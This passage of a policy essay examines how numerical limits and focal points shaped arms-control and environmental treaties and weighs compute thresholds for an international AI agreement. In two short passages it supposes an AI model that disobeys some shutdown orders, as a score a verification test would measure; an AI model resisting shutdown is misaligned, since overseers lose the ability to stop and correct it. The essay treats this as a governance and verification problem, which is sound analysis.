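The negotiators of START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, set some of its odd-looking limits by halving an existing force. The treaty's main limits were round numbers (1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads), but it also allowed only 154 "heavy" land-based missiles, carrying no more than 1,540 warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles, and the treaty counted each as carrying ten warheads, so the sub-limits cut this force in half, in line with the 50 percent reduction that Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985.

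New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, has a messier history. Semenov reconstructs it partly from leaked American diplomatic cables. The table shows the two sides' early proposals and the final limits, with the midpoints added.

| What the treaty limits | Early Russian figure | Early American figure | Midpoint | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 500 | 1,100 | 800 | 700 |
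| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 600 | 850 | 725 | 800 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,675 | 1,500 | 1,587.5 | 1,550 |

None of the final limits is at the midpoint. All are multiples of 50, but 1,500 and 1,600 warheads would both have been rounder than 1,550. Precedent may have influenced one opening position, since Russia's 1,675 was just below 1,700, the bottom of the range in the previous treaty, from 2002.

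The two sides agreed on the limits in package deals that also covered other disputes. Their presidents' security advisers and military chiefs helped negotiate these deals. The United States was still reviewing what nuclear forces it needed at the time. Anatoly Antonov, who led the Russian delegation, told his American counterpart that even 700 launchers, deployed and non-deployed, would be a serious concession, but Russia eventually accepted 800. These limits seem to have come much more from military requirements and bargaining than from a shared search for a prominent number.

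Troitskiy, citing senior negotiators, writes that the New START ceilings were not difficult to agree on. That is plausible for warheads, where the two sides' proposals differed by only 175, but less so for deployed missiles and bombers, where the American figure was more than twice the Russian one.

Negotiators have also failed to adopt an obvious round number. Before and after New START, American and Russian officials and analysts treated 1,000 deployed warheads as the lowest level that either country could accept. In 2013 President Obama said the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, which would have lowered the limit from 1,550 to about 1,030. Russia did not take up the idea, citing American plans for missile defence, an objection that choosing a round number did not address.

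### Midpoints and a temperature goal

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. The United States had wanted to eliminate almost all of them, while the European Community had begun by offering little more than a cap on production. A cut of 50 percent was roughly halfway between these positions. New scientific findings and the arrival of substitutes then made the 50 percent limit hard to defend, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000.

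A midpoint played a clearer part in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has yet to enter into force. Negotiators had to decide how many votes in the 51-seat Executive Council would be needed to approve an on-site inspection. In Schuessler and van der Rijt's volume, Mordechai Melamud and Rudolf Schuessler report proposals ranging from one-third of the council to three-quarters. The chairman favoured a simple majority of 26, and China had sought two-thirds, or 34. China then proposed 30, halfway between the two, and the other governments that supported the treaty accepted it, although nobody had a theory of why 30 was the right number.

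Splitting the difference rewards whoever makes the more extreme opening demand. Brown and Zartman add that when one side proposes it, the other can respond by proposing it again. If you ask for 100, I offer nothing and you suggest 50, I can then propose 25, halfway between 0 and 50. A compromise is more secure when it stands out for another reason, as equal shares do.

In talks on Sudan's oil, southern rebels demanded 60 percent of the revenue from wells in the south, while the government in Khartoum demanded 90 percent, which would have left the south with 10. The midpoint would have given the south 35 percent, but in 2004 the two sides agreed on 50. Brown and Zartman think equal shares gave both sides a point at which they could refuse further concessions.

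The goal of limiting global warming to 2°C began as a rough scientific judgment. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the previous several hundred thousand years. European environment ministers adopted 2°C above the pre-industrial level as a goal in 1996, and world leaders took it up at Copenhagen in 2009. The 2015 Paris Agreement set the goal at "well below 2°C" and included an aspiration of 1.5°C, which small island states had championed.

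Climate scientists had reason to think that the risks at 2°C of warming were serious, but they had not found that damage begins there or that 1.9°C is safe. The figure stands out partly because it is a whole number in Celsius, whereas the same goal in Fahrenheit is 3.6 degrees. Governments could still use it as a common aim and to judge whether their combined efforts were enough. But it did not specify how much each country should cut its emissions, the question on which their interests conflicted most.

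### Principles before numbers

Troitskiy concludes that the importance of numerical focal points in arms control "should not be overstated". He wrote in an earlier version of the argument, published in the Processes of International Negotiation Network's *PIN•Points* (2015), that their power had "failed to fully materialize". In his account, the parties mostly argue about which principle should guide the agreement, and the numbers follow fairly easily once they have settled that.

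Troitskiy's best example is the negotiation over tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet bloc had more of these than NATO, so Moscow wanted both sides to cut by the same percentage, while NATO wanted both to end up with the same amount. Both demands were forms of equality, but each favoured the side that made it. Gorbachev accepted NATO's principle in 1988, and the treaty of November 1990 set dozens of figures, including 20,000 tanks for each bloc. According to Troitskiy, most of these figures did not stand out.

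The example also shows that a principle may succeed for reasons other than its appeal. NATO's argument for equal final levels was already years old when Gorbachev accepted them, and he did so because he thought the Soviet Union had more troops in Eastern Europe than it needed or could afford. Numbers can also be hard to agree on after the principle is settled. In the 1970s, earlier talks on the same problem reached a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance in Central Europe but stalled over how many troops the Soviet bloc already had.

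Brown and Zartman give focal numbers a more definite role, late in a negotiation. In their view, negotiators first need a formula, such as "polluter pays" or equal treatment, and a prominent figure can then help them settle the details. In the talks on the North American Free Trade Agreement, the three countries spent eleven months looking for a basis for deciding how much of a car must originate in North America. Once they agreed to measure this by net cost, the United States asked for 65 percent, Canada would go no higher than 60, and they settled on the midpoint, 62.5.

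The nuclear test-ban talks of 1962 and 1963 show how arguing about the number first can lead to deadlock. The United States wanted on-site inspections to check whether suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, and his negotiators stayed at three. The Americans, who had earlier demanded as many as 20, would not go below seven.

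Neither government moved to five inspections, halfway between three and seven. Khrushchev regarded inspection as a cover for spying and thought he had already made a large concession. President Kennedy had to persuade a sceptical Senate that inspectors could catch a cheat. The two sides had also not agreed what an inspection would involve, and Soviet negotiators refused to discuss this until the Americans accepted their number. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The ban relied on a difference in kind, between underground tests and all others, instead of a disputed number of inspections, much as Schelling's account of limited war would suggest.

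Other agreements do without a negotiated number. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It bans biological weapons completely, and Krepon counts it among the treaties built on zero. But it sets no quantity for the agents themselves. Whether a stock is legal depends on its purpose, because a laboratory may need a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine.

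In the 1970s, the five countries with polar bears were negotiating hunting rules but could not agree on where national jurisdiction ended and international waters began. According to Brown and Zartman, the Soviet Union resolved this by proposing a hunting ban wherever the bears lived, except for traditional hunting in places where it already existed. The five countries accepted this rule, which used the status quo as its reference point but contained no number.

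Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments negotiated emission cuts for each industrialised party, including 8 percent for the European Union, 7 percent for the United States and 6 percent for Japan. Under the Paris Agreement, each government instead chooses and submits its own target, without needing the consent of others. Most of these targets are numerical, so other governments can compare them and criticise weak ones. Letting governments choose their own targets made it easier for nearly every country to join, but it also meant that the agreement does not ensure the targets add up to its temperature goal.

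These cases count against the claim that rival governments can agree only on numbers. They also suggest that two governments with different ideas of safe AI training would have to agree on what a test should measure before a memorable score could help resolve their disagreement. Agreeing on the number might then be comparatively easy, or they might get stuck on it, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

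### Other explanations for countable limits

Governments may choose countable limits mainly because they can monitor compliance with them. SALT I relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other equipment that one country can use without entering the other. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the warheads inside the missile. The need for monitoring explains well why the agreement limited launchers, even though warheads do the damage. It explains the values of the limits less well, since satellites could have checked a ceiling of 2,300 launchers just as well as one of 2,400.

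Satellites only partly explain even the choice of unit. START I and New START limited warheads with the help of on-site inspections, up to 18 a year under New START, and the Montreal Protocol relied mainly on countries' own reports of production and trade. But the history of SALT I suggests a danger for any numeric test of AI safety. Governments might choose a quantity because they can measure it, even if it has little to do with the risk they want to control.

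Schelling came to criticise arms control for "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers", in a 1985 article that Krepon discusses in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). He wanted arms control to favour weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate but were of little use for striking first. An agreement could reduce the number of missiles and still leave both sides more tempted to strike first in a crisis. Krepon replies that numbers were still a useful sign of whether nuclear dangers were growing or shrinking.

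Domestic politics may also explain why treaties use countable limits. A president can defend a limit of 2,400 launchers for each country to legislators more easily than a complicated balance of unequal forces. Senator Jackson's amendment made this kind of equality almost a condition of approval. Legislators also compare a treaty with the one before it. Semenov sums up the Republican case against New START as a complaint that it was not START I. During the New START talks, Russian negotiators argued that their own parliament might object to the number of warheads the United States could quickly add to its submarines. Equal ceilings do not guarantee ratification, however, since SALT II had them and was never ratified.

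These two explanations are compatible with Schelling's. A figure that is easy to monitor and defend at home is also one that a rival government may expect to see proposed. It is therefore difficult to tell from a successful treaty how much the figure's prominence helped the parties agree.

Relative power is a more serious rival explanation, because it implies that equal limits can favor one side. *Negotiating Primacy* disputes the usual view that START I rested on a shared idea of strategic stability, meaning a balance in which neither side has much reason to strike first or to race for more arms. Both governments used the term, but the article argues that the treaty reflected Washington's version, which focused on limiting the most threatening Soviet weapons and left advanced American ones relatively unrestricted. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic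 warheads on land-based missiles, compared with 24 percent for the United States. The treaty's limit of 154 heavy missiles applied to both countries, but only the Soviet Union had any.

If this account is right, the weaker side in START I accepted a principle it had not chosen, and round or equal figures may have made the outcome easier to present at home. That makes the treaty a poor example of a shared principle leading easily to agreed numbers. A government behind in AI would have reason to look closely at any "equal" threshold its rival proposed.

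The evidence also has a selection problem, because researchers usually study negotiations that produced a treaty, and treaties contain figures. Talks that failed often had simple figures too, including Khrushchev's three inspections and Kennedy's seven. In 1960 the United States and Canada proposed giving every coastal state six miles of territorial sea and another six miles of exclusive fishing. According to Brown and Zartman, this symmetrical plan fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. Measuring how much simple figures help would require comparing how often simple and awkward proposals succeed across all negotiations, including the failures. Neither their chapter nor Troitskiy's makes this comparison.

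### Limits that outlast their treaties

Governments sometimes keep to a limit when no treaty in force requires it. These cases help separate the effect of a shared number from the effects of law and ratification. If a limit coordinates expectations, each side has a reason to observe it as long as it thinks the other will.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) discusses the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 without a signed agreement. He thought the nuclear powers must have stopped partly because each side would probably resume if the other did. By the same reasoning as for poison gas, he expected a halt to all tests to last longer than one that exempted certain sizes or altitudes. He also thought it helped that a complete ban was somewhat arbitrary, since neither side would seem to have dictated it to the other. The clear line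 had helped the pause to form, but it did not keep the Soviet Union from resuming tests in September 1961.

SALT II is a harder case for Schelling's preference for all-or-nothing limits, because its figures were detailed and not especially prominent. President Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and it never entered into force. Both governments nevertheless said they would not undercut it as long as the other showed the same restraint. In 1985 the United States dismantled an older missile submarine when a new one went to sea, to stay within the limit of 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads. The two governments would not have arrived at 1,200 without negotiating, but by 1985 it was the only figure both had signed.

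The restraint was incomplete, however. The Soviet Union did not scrap the roughly 250 launchers and bombers that SALT II would have required it to cut to reach the limit of 2,250. Other limits required less sacrifice, and both governments could observe them while continuing to modernise their forces.

Both governments used the SALT limits as a guide for about seven years, until the United States chose to deploy a bomber that put it over one of them. In November 1986 it exceeded the limit of 1,320, which covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles, by deploying another converted bomber. Semenov dates the breach to May, but that was when Reagan, citing Soviet violations, announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. Moscow said it would continue to observe the limits for the time being.

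In a more recent case, Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the United States also stayed within them. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump told reporters this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called it a bad deal and said experts should work on a new treaty instead of extending the old one. Less than a week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

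Russia treated the expired ceilings as the natural place for both sides to stop, while the United States declined to commit to them. The Russian offer would have restricted Russia little, since a country can seldom add many missiles within a year, but it would have constrained the United States, which could add warheads quickly. Each government could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. But on-site inspections had stopped in 2020, so neither could check in person how many warheads the other's missiles carried, and a limit of 1,550 warheads was much harder to verify than a limit of 700 missiles and bombers.

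## Detecting violations and disagreements

A numerical limit guarantees that the rule is clear, but not that violations are easy to detect. Two governments can establish that one of them has broken the limit only if somebody can also observe the quantity and both accept the same reading of it. New START's warhead limit, for example, was just as clear after inspections stopped as before, but much harder to check.

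Suppose two governments agree that neither may keep more than 500 kilograms of nerve agent. The rule clearly forbids 501 kilograms. But 500 kilograms would fit in three oil drums, so neither government would have much idea how much the other had. Even if inspectors found a tank of the agent and measured its contents, they might get 520 kilograms where the owner's gauge showed 490. The governments would then still disagree about whether anyone had broken the rule.

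Even a clear rule requires the parties to agree on what to count. For example, American and Soviet negotiators did not know how many Soviet SS-20 missiles were equivalent to one American Pershing, and their talks stalled (Nelson 2018, *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*).

Numbers do have the narrower benefit of helping governments find out that they disagree. Two governments could easily sign a ban on "large" nuclear tests while one took "large" to mean above 100 kilotons and the other above 400. They would discover the difference only when somebody exploded a 300-kiloton bomb, and by then each would probably suspect the other of bad faith. If they had to write down a figure, they would have that argument before signing. A figure also narrows later disputes, because governments that disagree about whether a test exceeded 150 kilotons can at least compare measurements.

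### Estimating yields from a distance

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, agreed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what the limit was, but they argued about the treaty for some fourteen years. Both countries said they were observing the cap from 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

Neither government had instruments at the other's test sites, so each estimated yields from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the method. Analysts first calculated a magnitude from the P wave, a compression wave that is usually the first to arrive:

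magnitude = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the wave's largest amplitude in the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle, and C corrects for the distance the wave has travelled. The analysts averaged the results from several stations and converted the magnitude into a yield with a second formula:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction

Analysts derived the constants a and b from explosions whose yields they already knew. American analysts mainly used tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

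The formula therefore treated a Soviet test as if it had taken place in Nevada. This was misleading because the same bomb would produce a larger magnitude at the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The Kazakh site lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly.

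American scientists had seen a similar effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The site correction was supposed to remove this bias, but small errors in it had large effects because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose that b is 0.75 and that Kazakh explosions register 0.4 too high on the magnitude scale. With no correction, a 100-kiloton test would appear to be

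100 × 10^(0.4/0.75) ≈ 341 kilotons

With only half the necessary correction, it would still appear to be about 185 kilotons.

The two governments could have settled the size of the correction by exchanging data on past tests. The treaty's original protocol required each to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the United States went without data that might have improved its measurements. The exchange would still have left some doubt, because the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported.

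### Disputed violations

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but made lawful tests near the limit more likely to appear illegal.

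During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some critics of Moscow thought even the partial correction went too far. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. Under it, tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons counted as lawful. The paper also noted that most of the suspicious tests had taken place at one site, Shagan River in eastern Kazakhstan.

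Both arguments are weak. The Alaskan test had shown the need for a site correction more than a decade before Carter's government adopted one. If the rock at Shagan River transmitted waves unusually well, the misleadingly high readings would be concentrated there too.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed accusations that the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit on a failure to account properly for the two countries' geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have estimated yields above the limit, depending on the method. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed it. Random error could account for all of these apparent violations.

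Two of the accounts critical of Washington are not independent of each other, since van der Vink directed the congressional study. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site to show that monitoring was feasible. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, reached a similar conclusion from its own statistical study. The laboratory's verification director told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

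Officials also drew the wrong conclusions from the uncertainty. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and a Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kilotons could therefore have a true yield of 300. But the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and that three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all being measured that low. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency went further, calling Soviet violations likely on the grounds that the government could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

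### False alarms and missed violations

A simple calculation shows how often an honest government would look guilty. Suppose that estimates have no overall bias and that 95 percent of them fall within a factor of two of the true yield. Suppose also that the errors are log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve and that a reading of half the true yield is as likely as a reading of double. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is then

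ln 2 / 1.96 ≈ 0.354

A lawful 120-kiloton test will read above 150 if the error exceeds ln(150/120) ≈ 0.223, or 0.63 standard deviations. This happens about 26 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten such tests is

1 − (1 − 0.264)^10 ≈ 0.95

A 250-kiloton test, which is plainly illegal, will still read 150 or less about 7 percent of the time.

A government can reduce false alarms by objecting only when an estimate is well above the limit, but it will then miss more violations. The table compares estimates accurate to within a factor of two with those accurate to within a factor of 1.3. For each, it covers two rules: the government objects to any estimate above the limit, or only to estimates above the limit multiplied by the error factor.

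| Accuracy | Government objects above | Chance that one lawful 120-kiloton test draws an objection | Chance that ten such tests draw at least one | Chance that one 250-kiloton test draws none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 150 kilotons | 26% | 95% | 7% |
| Factor of 2 | 300 kilotons | 0.5% | 5% | 70% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 150 kilotons | 5% | 39% | Under 0.01% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

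With the cruder estimates, a government that objected only above 300 kilotons would miss most single violations. But if its rival conducted ten 250-kiloton tests, at least one would be estimated above 300 kilotons about 97 percent of the time. The Nixon and Ford administrations used similar reasoning when they accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty. They expected to detect sustained cheating and thought an occasional undetected violation would bring little military advantage.

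The treaty set the legal limit but not the reading that would justify an accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit, since police who know that radar and speedometers are imprecise do not stop every driver who appears slightly over. It thought that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would be needed to conclude that a violation was likely. Because bomb designers can't predict yields exactly, the two governments had also agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but they did not define "slight".

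The calculation assumes that the errors in different tests are independent, but most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields came from the site correction, which shifted every yield estimate at a site in the same direction. A correction that was too small could make a series of lawful tests look illegal, and more tests would not reveal the mistake. The remedy was to calibrate the site by measuring the yield of an explosion there with another method.

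A numeric test for resuming AI training could produce false results of the same kind. If a model disobeys one shutdown order in a thousand on average, and each order is an independent trial, it would meet the hypothetical standard of obeying at least 9,990 out of 10,000 orders about 58 percent of the time. Three such models would all meet it only about 20 percent of the time. Two governments could test the same model honestly and get different results.

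### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, which technicians use to estimate the yield. The Reagan administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable's crushing point could change an estimate near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

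Soviet scientists observed a test in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measurements gave the Nevada test a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department said the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the method Washington distrusted, had measured the same test at 140 kilotons, within the limit.

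The American explanation was reasonable, since a lawful test could easily have produced those readings. But the US government had often rejected the same explanation for Soviet tests. In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge, saying only that past evidence suggested a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

A new protocol in June 1990 allowed each country to use the cable method at the other's test site when a planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, and to record those tests at designated seismic stations on the other's territory. Inspectors could also examine the site when the planned yield exceeded 35 kilotons. The treaty and protocol entered into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test that October, so American inspectors never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion.

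The numerical limit helped make this dispute manageable, because both governments could trace their disagreement to the site correction and calibrate the test sites by experiment. If the limit had applied to "large" tests, no measurement could have settled whether a test exceeded it. But even with a numerical limit, neither government had to accept a given level of accuracy. The United States considered a factor of two sufficient in 1974 but later insisted on 1.3. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people believed that the United States had chosen the new standard because CORRTEX could meet it.

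### Permitted and banned missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. It allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, provided that neither country gave these defences the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles" or tested them "in an ABM mode". The treaty gave no speed or range at which a permitted defence became a banned one.

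This mattered little until the early 1990s, when the United States began developing more capable defences against missiles like those Iraq had fired in the Gulf War. The Clinton administration proposed drawing the line by the speed of the target alone, while Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptor. The treaty's wording had let both governments sign without settling this question, and they now had to negotiate over weapons that the United States was already building.

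In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two statements that classified missile defences by interceptor speed, target speed and target range. An interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second was permitted if it was tested only against targets with a speed of no more than 5 kilometres a second and a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. The limits on targets had some physical basis, because a missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres a second to travel 3,500 kilometres, while an intercontinental missile reaches about 7.

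The numerical limits were less useful for faster interceptors. The parties kept the same limits on test targets and banned space-based interceptors, but they could not agree to permit or forbid all other fast interceptors. Each government would decide for itself whether its own fast systems complied with the 1972 treaty.

The numbers also applied to each country's tests, which were easier to observe than its weapons' capabilities. Radar can measure a target's speed, but a defence tested only against slow missiles might still be able to hit a fast one, particularly with better sensors. Two governments could therefore agree on every measured speed and still disagree about whether a system threatened their long-range missiles. The 1997 statements never entered into force, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

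### Inspection and military secrets

Governments could resolve many disputes about readings by allowing closer inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments often refuse because an inspection that proves compliance may also reveal military secrets. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

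In their model, one state may arm secretly while the other monitors it. If we ignore the discount on later payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, in which case the other state notices, and d is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the combined benefit of the deal to both states, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. G is the cheating state's gain from becoming armed, compared with what it would receive if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of arming.

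Suppose p is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. Cheating is then worth 8, and the deal can hold only if d is at least one-third. If spies and satellites would detect only one attempt in five, the two states need inspections. Inspectors might detect half of all attempts, but they might also discover weaknesses in the host's air defences. If those discoveries made the monitoring state prefer attacking to keeping the deal, the host would have good reason to refuse inspections. Sometimes no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one state and safe enough for the other.

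Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. This left other governments unconvinced that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, although it had. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on arms would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. Limits on battleships, which governments could check through espionage, were more successful.

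Their argument fits the test-ban dispute less well. They acknowledge that domestic opponents often obstruct arms control, but think these opponents succeed because governments won't accept enough monitoring to reassure them. In 1987, members of Congress proposed installing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing to accept them. Van der Vink and Paine report that the White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory. Fear of inspection doesn't explain this refusal very well, since the stations would have been on Soviet soil. Van der Vink and Paine think opponents of a complete test ban wanted to keep the verification problem unsolved.

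### When counting requires less access than judging

Governments can most easily count objects that are large, few and visible from outside, such as missile silos. To judge whether the missiles inside are "defensive", a government would need to know their accuracy, their targets and perhaps its rival's war plans.

Counting small or hidden objects can require much more access. Inspectors who counted the warheads on a missile under New START had to stand beside it while the inspected country opened the front. But that country could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning much about their design. The two governments could agree to this because they knew in advance exactly what the inspectors needed to find out.

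People who have to make a judgment usually can't specify so narrowly what information they need. The inspectors in Iraq had to decide whether entire weapons programmes had ended, and almost any document, building or scientist might have been relevant. A panel deciding whether AI training was safe enough to resume might ask for a company's training methods, its failed experiments and the model's weights, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. The problem is worse for technology with both civilian and military uses, because inspectors could expose commercial secrets along with military ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both uses.

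Using a number does not always reduce the access inspectors need. CORRTEX produced a single figure, but foreign technicians had to work a few metres from a nuclear bomb to obtain it. Counting chips in a data centre may require as little disclosure as counting covered warheads. But to measure how often a rival's most advanced model obeys shutdown orders, someone would have to run the model, or the other government would have to trust the owner's report. The two governments might need an intermediary that could examine the model and disclose only the score. A panel could similarly protect secrets by announcing only whether training may resume, but both governments would have to trust its members.

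## Compute limits as focal numbers for AI

Two governments that wanted a compute cap could choose from many published figures, ranging from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP, a millionfold difference. A figure would have to stand out from the others to serve as a focal point, and it would also have to be a quantity that inspectors can check to be useful as a limit.

### The candidates and where they come from

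The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Developers planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also use 10^26. None of these laws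 forbids a model above its threshold.

Most proposed international agreements set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models above 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals to ban training above 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27.

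### Why the draft agreement uses 10^24

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the reasoning behind the draft's thresholds. It acknowledges at the outset that nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take. Developers have "scaling laws", formulas that predict from small training runs how much better a larger model will be at predicting text. But these formulas don't predict when a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as automate AI research, and they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same.

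The paper concludes that the cap should be cautious, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It sets the cap a little below the compute used to train some models that were close to the frontier in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The cap is also meant to leave a margin for the year or two before an agreement could take effect, because better algorithms would by then make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable.

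The other two figures have more practical origins. A hobbyist is unlikely to pass 10^22 by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The limit on post-training addresses the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 that already existed in mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop people from improving them much.

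A higher cap would have been easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team gave this little weight. They write that they "aren't tied to these specific thresholds".

The authors' reasons support a cap somewhat below the 2025 frontier, but they would support 7 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24 about as well as 10^24. People can settle on 10^24 because it is a power of ten, but only if they already share the authors' level of caution and their aim of preventing superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that someone worried mainly about unemployment might want a lower cap, since even slightly better models could put people out of work.

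### Too many round numbers

All but one of these figures are powers of ten, which Schelling found people tend to choose when they need to coordinate. That tendency would help two governments rule out 3.7 × 10^24, but they would still have seven about equally prominent candidates, from 10^21 to 10^27. They would be in the same position as the people who had to choose among the many crossroads on Schelling's map and failed to meet.

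The exponents also make the options look closer together than they are. A negotiator who moves from 10^25 to 10^24 seems to have conceded one step but has given up nine-tenths of the permitted compute. If one government proposed 10^26 and the other 10^24, they might well settle on 10^25, which is the midpoint in exponents and also the European figure. But if the government that wanted the lower limit expected this, it could open with 10^22 to make 10^24 the midpoint.

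Existing laws offer two possible focal numbers, 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 FLOP in American states, so they don't single one out. China set neither. Both thresholds trigger reporting requirements, and a government could reasonably object that a number chosen for reporting is a poor guide to where a ban should start.

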